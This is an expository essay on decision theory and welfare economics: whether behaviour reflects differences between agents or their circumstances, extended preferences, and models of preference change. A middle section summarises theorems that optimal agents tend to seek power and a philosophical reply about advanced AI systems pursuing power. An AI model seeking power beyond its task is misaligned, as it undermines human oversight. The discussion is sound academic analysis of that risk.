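The experiment did not control for the students' circumstances outside the room, though. A student who kept everything may have been behind with her rent. Andreoni and Miller's utility functions rank outcomes only by the money that changes hands in the experiment, not by what the students already had. The functions also don't distinguish between motives. A student who split the money equally may have worried about what the experimenters would think of her. When tokens were worth the same to both students, Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave away 23 percent on average.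 People gave 9 and 15 percent in two other studies, which used "double blind" procedures meant to stop even the experimenters from knowing who gave what.

A common environment also reveals only the differences that its options let people express. In the fifth session, Andreoni and Miller added five decisions in which the division of points was fixed and the student chose how much each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. One of these divisions gave the student 10 points and the other person 130. At 10 cents a point, the student would get $1 and the other person $13. At 6 cents, they would get $0.60 and $7.80. None of the three types would choose less than 10 cents, since that makes both people poorer. Yet 8 of the 34 students did, mostly when the other person was ahead. In the ordinary decisions, someone who hated being behind could have kept all the tokens and would have looked selfish.

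### Differences nobody measured

Outside the laboratory, an economist often sees each person choose only once and knows little about them. She may know that 70 percent of commuters in a town take the bus and 30 percent cycle, but not why any particular commuter does. A *random utility model* represents what she doesn't know by a random term. The utility of option $i$ to person $n$ is

$$U_{ni} = V_i + \varepsilon_{ni}$$

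where $V_i$ depends on things she has measured, such as the fare and the journey time, and $\varepsilon_{ni}$ stands for everything else. Each person takes the option with the higher total. The economist can't predict what one commuter will do, but if she assumes a distribution for $\varepsilon$, she can predict how many will take the bus. Under the most popular assumption, which gives the *logit* model, the proportion is

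$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_{\text{bus}}-V_{\text{bike}})/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the unobserved part varies.

If 70 percent take the bus, then $(V_{\text{bus}}-V_{\text{bike}})/\sigma$ is about 0.85. The gap in measured utility could be 0.85 with a $\sigma$ of 1, or 1.7 with a $\sigma$ of 2. Suppose 70 percent of students but only 60 percent of pensioners take the bus, with the same fares and journey times. The pensioners may like the bus less on average, or they may like it just as much on average but vary more among themselves, which pulls the proportion towards a half.

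A worse problem with $\varepsilon$ is that it can stand for at least three things. In one town, 70 percent of people prefer the bus and the rest prefer cycling. In a second town, everyone slightly prefers the bus but takes the bicycle by mistake on three mornings out of ten. In a third, everyone has the same tastes and nobody makes mistakes, but 30 percent of people live beside a cycle path that the economist doesn't know about. On any one morning, all three towns produce the same figures. The split comes from a difference in taste only in the first town. In the third, the commuters were not in the same environment, and the council could get many more of them to cycle by extending the path.

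Watching the same people for several weeks helps identify the town where people make mistakes. Each commuter there will sometimes cycle and sometimes take the bus, while everyone in the other two towns sticks to one or the other. But watching won't distinguish people who like cycling from people who live beside the path, because both cycle every day.

Biologists have measured how much of the variation in behaviour comes from lasting differences between animals. *Variation in Decision Making* (Dall, Gosling and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of how boldly three-spined sticklebacks from 12 Welsh populations approached a predator to inspect it. Differences between populations accounted for 9.4 percent of the variation, differences between fish in the same population for 41.2 percent, and variation within individual fish for the remaining 49.4 percent. So if one stickleback acts more boldly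 than another today, that is only moderate evidence that it is generally bolder. Across many species and kinds of behaviour, according to Dall and colleagues, stable differences between individuals account for about 37 percent of the variation on average. The rest could include measurement errors, unnoticed changes in the animal's surroundings, and changes in the animal itself, such as hunger.

Even if we assume that $\varepsilon$ is all taste, we may not be able to find out who has which tastes. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that with up to three options, the proportions choosing each option from every possible menu determine how many people have each ranking, but with four options they may not. Suppose everyone at a party prefers both wine and beer to both tea and coffee, half of them prefer wine to beer, and half prefer tea to coffee. The wine lovers might all prefer tea,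 or they might all prefer coffee. The proportion taking each drink will be the same in both cases, whatever combination the host puts out. The host has to offer the same guest more than one menu to learn which case it is, as Andreoni and Miller did with their students.

### When almost anyone would do the same

If a theatre catches fire and everyone leaves, we say that the woman in row F left because of the fire rather than because of anything special about her, since almost anyone in her seat would have done the same. This is the converse of the inference about Ann and Ben. If nearly every possible agent would act alike in an environment, then the environment explains the act. To use this inference, we need a way to count possible agents.

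Suppose a path to the left leads to one outcome, $A$, and a path to the right leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three outcomes, $B$, $C$ and $D$. We know nothing about what the agent likes, so we draw her utilities for the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be her favourite, so she goes left with probability 1/4 and right with probability 3/4. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. With $n$ outcomes on the right, she goes right with probability $n/(n+1)$. If there are 99, that is 99 percent of the time, and we can predict it knowing almost nothing about her.

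For the same reason, an act that the environment explains well is poor evidence about the agent. If she goes right, we learn only that $A$ isn't her favourite, which was already likely, and we still can't tell which of the other three is. If she goes left, we know $A$ is her favourite.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result of this kind. They had artificial agents in mind, but the result applies to any agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a positive or negative reward in each. An *optimal policy* is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states, without assuming that the rewards are independent. Suppose the agent cares about her long-run average reward, and one set of long-run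 outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that we can match each member of the smaller set with a member of the larger one by swapping their labels. Then, under a further condition on the remaining outcomes, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

At the fork, we can prove more than "at least as many". Let the utilities be 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. If $A$ gets the 10, the agent goes left. Swapping $A$'s utility with $B$'s, $C$'s or $D$'s then gives an assignment where she goes right. No two of these swaps give the same assignment, so there are three times as many assignments where she goes right, 18 against 6. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves in general that $n$ such swaps guarantee at least $n$ times as many.

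Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state, roughly, as the reward she could get from there if she acted optimally, averaged over the reward functions she might have. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the left path has a power of 1/2 and the right path 3/4. But the route to more power isn't always the one most agents take. In one of their examples, a route to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, even though the other route leads to a state with a power of 3/4. Everything worth reaching by the lower-power route can also be reached by the other, but only by a detour.

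The 2019 theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are seldom fully observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli relax the requirement of optimality. An agent who picks one of the four outcomes at random, without wanting anything, will also go right three times out of four. The later proof requires that when an agent would go left, rearranging her utilities can send her right. This excludes a "stubborn" agent, who does the same thing whatever her utilities are. If everyone at the fork turns left out of habit, adding outcomes on the right won't change what they do.

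The more serious limit is that counting rearrangements gives a probability only if each one is equally likely. Suppose that $A$ is the agent's own home and the other three outcomes are strangers' houses. Of the 24 assignments of utilities, 18 still favour going right, but most people will go left, because real people's utilities aren't spread evenly over the assignments. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about the designers of artificial agents, who usually try to choose a good reward function rather than pick one at random. The utilities must also be independent. If $B$, $C$ and $D$ are three bottles of the same beer, the agent likes them all equally, and the probability that she goes right falls to 1/2. The fire in the theatre explains why everyone left only because nearly all actual people want to avoid being burned, so even this explanation relies on the agents being alike in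 that respect.

The result also depends on the agent being able to choose again at the junction. Suppose that the right path instead leads to $B$, $C$ or $D$ by lottery, with equal chances. She now compares $A$ with the average of the other three. If the distribution of utilities is symmetric, she is as likely to prefer one path as the other. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves that this holds for any two acts in any one-off decision, if we draw the agent's desires at random from distributions that are independent and symmetric around a common average. With three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen, provided that the agent may also care about which act she performs, so no act can have more than a 50 percent chance. Random desires therefore never produce the near-unanimity in one-off decisions that would let us ignore the agent. Gallow does find a bias towards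 acts that leave more choices for later, as the right path does when the agent can choose again at the junction.

Some philosophers have argued that advanced AI systems would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help her achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His objection applies to using the arithmetic at the fork for a real choice while counting only where each path leads, because an agent may also care about what she has to do to get there. The arithmetic itself still holds, since its utilities already include everything the agent cares about.

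## Redescribing differences between agents as differences in circumstances

If Dora bought flood insurance only because she had received a flood map, the difference between her and Emil began in their environments. The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm, John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow thought we could trace every difference in preferences to people's circumstances in this way, and that if we described those circumstances fully enough, we would find that everyone had the same preferences. Stigler and Becker asked economists to assume shared tastes because the assumption was useful, but Kolm, Harsanyi and Arrow argued that people really must share them.

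Take two people who disagree. Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, because she values understanding more than a high income. Neil would rather be a banker, because he values a high income more. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Something caused Olga and Neil to have different preferences. Perhaps Olga grew up in a house full of books, and Neil's parents were always short of money.
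2. We can add this cause to the options. Olga and Neil now compare an academic's life after a bookish childhood with a banker's life after a poor one.
3. Since the childhoods are now part of what Olga and Neil are comparing, they no longer make them rank things differently.
4. If Olga and Neil still disagree, something else must be causing it, and we can add that to the options too. Once we have added everything, they will agree.

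Kolm called the preference that everyone would then share a *fundamental preference*. According to John Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Arrow counted the ability to enjoy wines and tell them apart as one of a person's goods, alongside the wine itself. On this view, a guest who leaves her glass half full wants the same goods as a connoisseur but has less of that ability. Harsanyi thought that if we knew all of someone's genes and all of her past, we could predict her preferences from psychological laws that are the same for everyone.

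### Why they wanted a shared preference

Suppose a council has one flat to allocate and wants to give it to whichever of two applicants, Emily and Faruk, is worse off. Many economists accept *ordinalism*, which holds that one thing is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it, and that preferences are our only evidence about wellbeing. Emily and Faruk each prefer having the flat to not having it, but neither preference compares Emily without the flat to Faruk without it. Most ordinalists conclude that the council can't know who is worse off.

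Kolm, Harsanyi and Arrow wanted to keep ordinalism and still make the comparison. In *Justice and Equity* (1997; first published in French in 1971), Kolm uses the fundamental preference to support a rule he calls practical justice, which is to take care of the most miserable first. To apply this rule, the council needs to know who is most miserable, but not by how much. This suited Kolm, who thought it made sense to compare people's levels of satisfaction but not to make general-purpose measurements of the gaps between them.

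The comparison requires *extended preferences*, which rank pairs $(a, i)$, where $(a, i)$ means living in conditions $a$ with all of person $i$'s characteristics, including $i$'s tastes and values. If everyone would rather be Faruk without the flat than Emily without the flat, the council has some reason to think that Emily is worse off. But if you would rather be Faruk and I would rather be Emily, neither preference can settle who is worse off. So the economists needed people's extended preferences to agree.

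It isn't obvious that anyone can prefer to be someone else. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, discuss Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. Makena can't sensibly want it to be true that Makena is identical to Laurence, since she knows this is impossible. Greaves and Lederman solve the problem by comparing her preference to beliefs about who one is. The philosopher John Perry once noticed that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, but he straightened the sack in his trolley only when he realised that he was the one spilling it. We can describe such beliefs with *centred worlds*, each of which is a possible world together with one person in it. Makena's extended preferences rank centred worlds, so she can rank being herself and eating meat against being Laurence and eating fish. Her ordinary preference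 for meat over fish is the special case in which the person at the centre is always Makena.

Makena doesn't have to forget who she is to have these preferences, just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick. But Makena can't choose to be Laurence, so we can't infer this preference from her choices. Choices about one's own future come closest to revealing such a preference. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines that Paul can go to art school and keep his artist's values, or go to business school and come out with a banker's. If he picks art school, we learn something about which values he wants to have.

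### What people contemplate and what they undergo

Extended preferences seem at first to differ from person to person as much as ordinary ones do. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with an adviser's, and he expects that a financial adviser would prefer the opposite. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now if he were an adviser, but he prefers the academic's life because he values it now.

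His reply to the causal argument is that it confuses causes of preference with objects of preference. Suppose that a woman cares about comfort, $c$, and excitement, $e$, and that comfort matters more to her as she gets older. If $q$ is her age, we can represent her preferences by

$$U(c,e;q) = \frac{q}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{q}{100}\right)\log e$$

The variables before the semicolon are what she contemplates, the amounts of comfort and excitement in her options. The variable after it, $q$, is what she undergoes, in this case her age. For each value of $q$, the function gives one ranking of the options, but it gives no ranking across different values of $q$.

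To see why, divide $U$ by $q/100$. This gives

$$V(c,e;q) = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{q}-1\right)\log e$$

At any given age, $V$ is $U$ multiplied by a positive number, so it ranks the options in the same way and represents her preferences equally well. Neither function measures how she feels about her age. Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both thirty and sixty. Using natural logarithms, $U$ rises from 3.81 to 3.93 between those ages, while $V$ falls from 12.70 to 6.55. If we took these changes to show whether she likes getting older, the two functions would give opposite answers.

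Nobody would make this mistake about age, but it's easier to make when people also have preferences about the cause. Suppose that comfort is addictive, so that the weight on comfort depends on how much of it she is enjoying now, which we can call $h$:

$$U(c,e;h) = \frac{h}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{h}{100}\right)\log e$$

Comfort now appears twice, as $c$, which she contemplates, and as $h$, which she experiences. Let the options be (60,40) and (40,60), where the first number is units of comfort and the second is units of excitement.

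| Comfort she enjoys now | $U$ of (60,40) | $U$ of (40,60) | $V$ of (60,40) | $V$ of (40,60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 60$ | 3.93 | 3.85 | 6.55 | 6.42 |
| $h = 40$ | 3.85 | 3.93 | 9.63 | 9.83 |

When she has 60 units of comfort she prefers (60,40), and when she has 40 units she prefers (40,60). $U$ and $V$ both represent these preferences, and so does $U$ multiplied by $h/100$. Her preferences don't determine which option is better overall when each is judged as she would judge it if she had it, because these three equally good representations give different answers. To calculate the answers, we replace $h$ with $c$, so that (60,40) gets its value from the top row and (40,60) from the bottom row. With $U$, the two options tie at 3.93. With $V$, (60,40) gets 6.55 and (40,60) gets 9.83, so the second seems much better. With $U$ multiplied by $h/100$, the values are 2.36 and 1.57, so the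 first seems better.

Economists have made this mistake when modelling addiction. Broome's example is a model by Menahem Yaari, in which a person who has drunk more whisky in the past wants it more now. In Broome's simplified version, her utility today is $w_1w_2 + b_2$, where $w_1$ is the whisky she drank yesterday and $w_2$ and $b_2$ are the whisky and bread she has today. If she has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread today, raising yesterday's whisky from 1 unit to 3 raises her utility from 8 to 12. Yaari assumed that such a rise is good for her, other things being equal. But $w_2 + b_2/w_1$ represents the same preferences, and it falls from 8 to 4. Yesterday's whisky made her want whisky today. She may have no preference about how much of it she drank. (Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.)

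### Where the causal argument fails

Harsanyi's laws would give us a universal function $U(x;q)$, where $x$ is a complete life, including the childhood and tastes that go with it, and $q$ lists everything that caused the preferences of the person ranking these lives. This function would be the same for everyone, but it would contain a different ranking for every value of $q$, and Olga and Neil have different values of $q$.

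So the argument goes wrong at step 3. When we add Neil's poor childhood to the banker's life, Olga contemplates that childhood without undergoing it. She still grew up among books, and her values still affect how she ranks the two packages. She can consistently think that even a banker who loves banking, and whose whole past has prepared him for it, has the less worthwhile life. Broome calls it a fantasy that someone could escape the causes of her preferences by including them in what she is thinking about. Adding more causes at step 4 doesn't help, because Olga has to contemplate those from her own position too.

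Trying to get a single ranking by judging each life as the person living it would is the same mistake as replacing $h$ with $c$. Putting everyone's preferences on a common scale might seem to at least remove the arbitrary choice between $U$ and $V$. Voorhoeve considers a scale on which the possible life a person considers best gets 1 and the one they consider worst gets 0. A life gets 0.8 if the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best life and a 20 percent chance of the worst.

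Paul has an artist's values. He gives 0.8 to being a struggling artist and 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's values. If he became that banker, he would give the banker's life 1. If we judge each life by the values that go with it, the artist's life gets 0.8 and the banker's gets 1, so becoming a banker would count as an improvement. But Paul doesn't want to become one, so the numbers don't represent his preferences, even though the common scale gives each life a single number.

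They might not represent anybody's. Suppose that the scores were these instead (the numbers are invented):

| | Struggling artist | Successful banker |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by an artist's values | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Judged by a banker's values | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Paul prefers the artist's life whether he has an artist's values or a banker's. But if we judge the artist's life by an artist's values and the banker's life by a banker's, the banker's life scores higher, 0.7 to 0.5. Broome points out that a function that merges the causes of preferences with their objects can rank two lives in the opposite order from everyone.

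### Taking on all of another person's characteristics

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first in Harsanyi's work, and he thinks that Arrow used it too. This second argument doesn't depend on what caused anyone's preferences. If Olga took on every one of Neil's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left, so living as Neil would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same is true for anyone else. If Neil's life is better than Emily's, it would therefore be better for anyone to live as Neil than as Emily. And if people prefer what is better for them, as ordinalism says, everyone must prefer being Neil to being Emily.

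Broome accepts all of this except the last step. An ordinalist could defend that step by saying that getting what we prefer makes our lives better. This is plausible when Olga chooses her own career. But her preference for being Neil rather than Emily can't make Neil's life better than Emily's, since it has nothing to do with either of them.

Alternatively, the ordinalist could say that people usually know what is good for them. But people also make mistakes, so the most she can conclude is that everyone's rational and well-informed extended preferences agree. Arrow and Harsanyi both accepted this limit. Broome thinks even the limited conclusion is implausible, because Olga and Neil can disagree without either being ignorant or irrational. They give different weights to knowledge and comfort, and he doubts there is a correct set of weights. In a later paper, *Extended preferences* (1998),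 he concludes that ordinalism rules out comparisons of wellbeing between people. He thinks this is a good reason to reject ordinalism, since we can obviously make such comparisons.

Broome suspects that people find the second argument convincing because they assume a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness. If it did, there would always be a fact about which of two lives contained more of it.

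Some people do judge lives in this way, and for them the redescription works. Voorhoeve imagines two hedonists, one who enjoys music but not food and one who enjoys food but not music. They choose differently between a concert and a dinner, but both rank complete lives, including the tastes that go with them, by how much pleasure they contain. So they have the same extended preferences, and they choose differently because different things give them pleasure. We can count this difference as part of their circumstances, as Arrow wanted to do with the ability to enjoy wine. But their extended preferences agree because both hedonists care only about pleasure, and we couldn't have inferred that agreement from the fact that their tastes have causes.

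The opposite case is also possible. Voorhoeve's two gourmands enjoy exactly the same dishes and would order the same dinner from any menu, but one would happily give up his taste for food to gain a taste for music, and the other wouldn't. We could never discover this difference by watching what they order.

### Rawls's objection

John Rawls's 1982 article *Social Unity and Primary Goods* objected to the picture of people in Kolm's argument. Rawls thought that how we compare people's lives depends on what we take a person to be, and that the usual utilitarian approach in economics assumes all rational people pursue one common good. He called people who shared a single highest preference "bare persons", because they would give up any conviction or loyalty if a different one promised them a more satisfying life.

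This is mostly an objection to treating people as if they ranked their possible values only by how easy they were to satisfy, but it also bears on whether people do rank them that way. Voorhoeve observes that being committed to ending world poverty involves wanting to go on caring about it, and that friends work to keep their affection for each other alive. A person who ranked her values only by ease of satisfaction couldn't have such commitments. Most people do seem to have some, so they probably don't rank lives as the two hedonists do.

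Rawls proposed judging justice by people's shares of *primary goods*, things such as income and wealth that are useful for pursuing almost any plan of life. This avoids the need for a shared preference, but Kolm complained that someone still has to decide how to measure power or self-respect, and how to weigh each against income.

### Making rational people agree

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that the causal argument fails, and they go on to ask whether an ordinalist could manage with less agreement. Suppose that Olga and Neil are the only two people, and that each of them could work at a university or at a bank. Each life includes the tastes of the person who lives it. They rank the four lives as follows (the case is invented, but has the structure of the one that Greaves and Lederman use):

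| | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neil as an academic | Olga as a banker |
| Second | Olga as an academic | Neil as a banker |
| Third | Olga as a banker | Neil as an academic |
| Worst | Neil as a banker | Olga as an academic |

Olga ranks both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. But they agree that Neil's academic life would be better than Olga's, and that Olga's banking life would be better than Neil's. Perhaps Neil would get the nicer department and Olga the nicer bank.

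An ordinalist wants to respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also any comparison on which everyone agrees. Then Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it. She is better off as a banker than Neil would be as a banker, because they both think so. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it. And he is better off as an academic than Olga would be as an academic, because they both think so. These comparisons form a cycle, so no ranking of the four lives can satisfy the ordinalist.

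She could avoid the loop by requiring everyone to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does, and Olga's as Olga does. Harsanyi adopted this requirement, which he called the *principle of acceptance*, and defended it as a form of consumers' sovereignty, the idea that a person's own preferences should decide what is in her interests. But Greaves and Lederman point out that I can let you order whatever you like in a restaurant and still think that if I were you, with your tastes, I would rather have the fish. Similarly, Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would prefer them to be frustrated if she had them, and she could think this while being well informed and consistent.

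A stronger requirement is that rational people never prefer a life that they know is worse. This does give the ordinalist the principle of acceptance, since she thinks that Neil's preferences settle which of his own lives are better for him. But if Olga's life were at least as good as Neil's, every rational and informed person would have to rank it at least as high. So whenever two such people have opposite preferences about two lives, the lives aren't comparable. In a whole country, someone will nearly always disagree. One person who thinks that education is a curse would be enough to stop us from saying that an educated woman is better off than an uneducated woman whose life is otherwise similar. This would rule out almost all the comparisons that Kolm, Harsanyi and Arrow wanted to make.

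The ordinalist could go further and count people as rational only if their extended preferences exactly match the facts about which lives are better. Rational people would then agree by definition. But she also wants to explain those facts by what rational people prefer, so her explanation is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they believe the truths of arithmetic. And because Robert would have to agree with Sarah, what he would prefer if he were fully rational could depend on whether she exists, even if he doesn't care about her.

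Even if this version worked, it wouldn't help explain why Neil works at a bank. He works there because of his actual values, which may be very different from the ones he would share with everyone else if he were perfectly rational.

### The same laws and different preferences

Harsanyi may still have been right about the laws. Perhaps the same function $F$ takes each person's genes and history, $q$, and gives their preferences, $F(q)$. Then if Neil had had exactly Olga's genes and history, he would have had her preferences. But his history was different, so his $F(q)$ is different, and he and Olga would choose differently even if they were offered the same two jobs.

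We can move $q$ into the environment, as we did with the donor's wealth. Olga and Neil then share $F$ and differ only in their environments. But $F$ isn't a preference, because it doesn't rank an academic's life against a banker's until we supply a history, and then it gives the preferences of someone with that history. So someone who says that Olga and Neil are the same agent in different circumstances is using "agent" to mean a law about how people come to have preferences, whereas an agent in the usual sense already has them.

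The two descriptions are useful for different purposes. If a government wants more academics in thirty years, it might look for the parts of $q$ that lead children to value understanding, and put more books in schools. If a university wants to hire Neil this year, it has to appeal to the values he already has, because his childhood is over. It could offer him a higher salary, which might well work, since he cares about having a high income.

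## When the agent and the environment both vary

Suppose Neil does move to a university ten years later. By then the university has raised its salaries, so his environment has changed. But he is also ten years older and may care less about money, so the agent may have changed too. We can ask whether he did change and, if so, how much of his move is due to each change.

### What changed

An agent's preferences can change because she learns a fact, revises her earlier beliefs, or comes to want different things. The philosopher Richard Bradley compares a model of each in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). He uses "Becker's thesis" to mean Stigler and Becker's proposal to explain behaviour without any changes or differences in taste.

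| Model | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | can change | fixed | fixed |
| Jeffrey conditioning | can change | can change | fixed |
| Generalised conditioning | can change | can change | can change |

The formulas below come from *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007). Let $p(X)$ be the probability that the agent gives to a proposition $X$, and let $v(X)$ be the *desirability* of $X$, meaning how good it would be for her to learn that $X$ is true. After the change, $p$ and $v$ become $q$ and $w$. The desirability of an option is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each is if she takes the option.

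One of Bradley's examples is choosing a bottle of wine for a dinner party. Say that Greta doesn't know what her friends are cooking, but thinks there is a 0.4 chance of fish and a 0.6 chance of meat. Her desirabilities (the numbers are invented) are:

| | With fish | With meat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Red wine | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

She takes red. A month later the same friends invite her again, and she takes white.

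Perhaps she phoned them this time and they said they were cooking fish. Then classical conditioning explains the switch. If $A$ is the fact she learned, and $T$ is a proposition that is bound to be true, her new attitudes are

$$q(X) = p(X\mid A), \qquad w(X) = v(AX) - v(A) + v(T)$$

The formula subtracts $v(A)$ because fish is no longer news once she knows about it. Since $v(A)$ and $v(T)$ are the same for both wines, she only needs to compare white with fish (8) to red with fish (2). She already preferred white supposing there would be fish, and now that she knows there will be, she prefers it unconditionally.

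Or perhaps she learned nothing for certain. The line was bad and she thought she heard "fish", or she reconsidered how often these friends cook it, and she now puts the chance at 0.7. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases. Let the $A_i$ be a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, such as fish and meat. Then

$$q(X) = \sum_i p(X\mid A_i)\,q(A_i), \qquad w(X) = \sum_i v(XA_i)\,q(A_i\mid X) - k$$

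The rule for $q$ is Jeffrey's, and Bradley adds the one for $w$. The constant $k$ is the amount by which the world now looks better than she had thought. It is the same for both wines, so it doesn't affect her choice. Without $k$, white is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and red is worth 4.1.

The third possibility is that she spent the summer with people who drink white wine with everything, and has come to love it with meat. She still thinks the chance of fish is 0.4, but white with meat is now worth 10 to her instead of 3. Generalised conditioning allows for this:

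$$w(X) = \sum_i \left[v(XA_i) + w(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] q(A_i\mid X)$$

The new part, $w(A_i) - v(A_i)$, is the change in how much she wants $A_i$. If we list only fish and meat as possibilities, this part adds the same amount to the value of both wines and can't change her choice. So we have to list the four combinations of wine and food and give each its own new desirability. White is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2, and red is still worth 6.2.

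| What happened to Greta | Chance of fish | White | Red | What she would take if she knew it was meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.2 | Red |
| She learned it was fish | 1 | 8 | 2 | Red |
| She revised her beliefs | 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | Red |
| Her taste changed | 0.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | White |

Her friends see the same switch from red to white in all three cases. They could learn more from what she prefers on the supposition that there will be meat (last column). If only her beliefs about the food have changed, she should still prefer red on that supposition. The conditioning formulas are correct only if the agent's preferences on the supposition of each $A_i$ stay the same, a condition Bradley calls *rigidity*.

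The test isn't perfect. If white with meat had risen only from 3 to 7, Greta would still have switched, since white would be worth 7.4 on average. But she would have taken red if she knew it was meat, so her friends would have missed the change in her taste. They would have to find out how much more she liked red, perhaps by asking what she would pay to swap bottles. The same gap appears in a condition that Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, take from Bradley's 2009 article. It says that an agent's fundamental desires are unchanged if, for any two complete possible worlds $\omega$ and $\omega'$,

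$$w(\omega) \ge w(\omega') \iff v(\omega) \ge v(\omega')$$

If we treat Greta's four combinations as the worlds, they rank in the same order whether white with meat is worth 3 or 7. So for choices under uncertainty, we also need the gaps in value between worlds to stay in proportion.

Rigidity can also fail when someone learns a fact. Bradley points out that a person who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change more of her attitudes than the fact alone would justify. So will someone who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily. An agent's beliefs about whether she will do something are also not always independent of her beliefs about what would happen if she did. If she becomes more confident that the bus would make her late, she will think she is less likely to take it. For this reason, Bradley regards the formulas as tools for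 judgement, not as universal laws of logic.

### How far beliefs can go

Models with fixed desires can explain quite a lot, because beliefs affect preferences in two ways. They can change what an agent expects an option to lead to. Bradley imagines a friend who serves either takeaway pizza, which Bradley likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely eat. When his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, he becomes certain that there will be pizza, and he now wants to be invited. Beliefs can also change how good an option is in the circumstances. Bradley has hay fever and hopes that his friend won't serve lunch in the garden. When the pollen count turns out to be low, he hopes that lunch will be in the garden, although the pollen has no effect on where the friend serves it.

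Becker's thesis requires that we be able to explain every change in this way. Suppose Greta now takes white even when she knows there will be meat. We could still say that her tastes are the same, but that she has come to believe her friends look down on people who bring red. If that is true, we would expect her to keep ordering red with steak in restaurants. If she orders white there too, we need another belief to explain it. Strohmaier and Messerli quote with approval Bradley's view that the beliefs we invent to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as changes in taste, and no better constrained by evidence. This doesn't prove that tastes change, but it removes the main reason for assuming they don't, which was that explanations by taste are too easy.

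New information can change what someone fundamentally wants. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference *fundamental* if it doesn't rest on any of the agent's other preferences. They imagine an outgoing person who loses her interest in parties after learning from a letter that someone she loves has died. The news changed her desires directly, without her inferring that parties are less fun than she had thought. So when a piece of news changes how someone behaves, we can't conclude from this that her desires stayed the same.

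It may help to ask what would happen if the news turned out to be false. Bradley shows that an agent who updates by generalised conditioning can always undo the change, as long as she hasn't completely ruled out any of the possibilities. If Greta thought she heard "fish" but then learns that she misheard, she should go back to red. Someone whose grief has changed her may not go back to her old life straight away, even if she learns that the letter was a mistake. But she might, out of relief, so the test is only a rough guide.

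### Changes in what matters to the agent

Generalised conditioning permits almost any change of taste, so it doesn't predict much about which changes will occur. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, tried to say more. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, such as a car's convenience and energy efficiency. At any given time only some of these dimensions influence the agent, and they call these *motivationally salient*. If $S$ is the set of salient dimensions, the utility of option $x$ is

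$$u_S(x) = \sum_{j\in S} v_j(x_j)$$

where $v_j(x_j)$ is the value that the agent puts on the option's position on dimension $j$. Here is one of their examples with invented numbers.

| Salient dimensions | Large car | Small car |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 8 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 10 | 11 |

A buyer who thinks only about convenience buys the large car. If she also starts to care about efficiency, she buys the small one, even though she knew all along that large cars use a lot of fuel.

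Dietrich and List derive this formula from two assumptions. The first is that the agent is indifferent between options that don't differ on any salient dimension. The second is that when another dimension becomes salient, her preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension, though a slightly weaker version is enough. They prove that, when at least three dimensions can matter to her, her preferences satisfy both assumptions if and only if some set of values $v_j$ gives all her rankings. With ten dimensions, for example, ten value functions determine the rankings for all 1,024 possible sets of salient dimensions, which without the assumptions could be unrelated to each other.

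They also argue that these changes aren't hidden changes in information. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring how policies affect the poor, even though he remembers everything he knew about poverty. Someone who updates her beliefs by classical conditioning never becomes uncertain again about what she has learned, but people can both gain and lose concerns. The model still allows for ordinary learning. If the agent is uncertain which outcome an option will produce, new information changes the probabilities, while a change in what is salient changes $u_S$.

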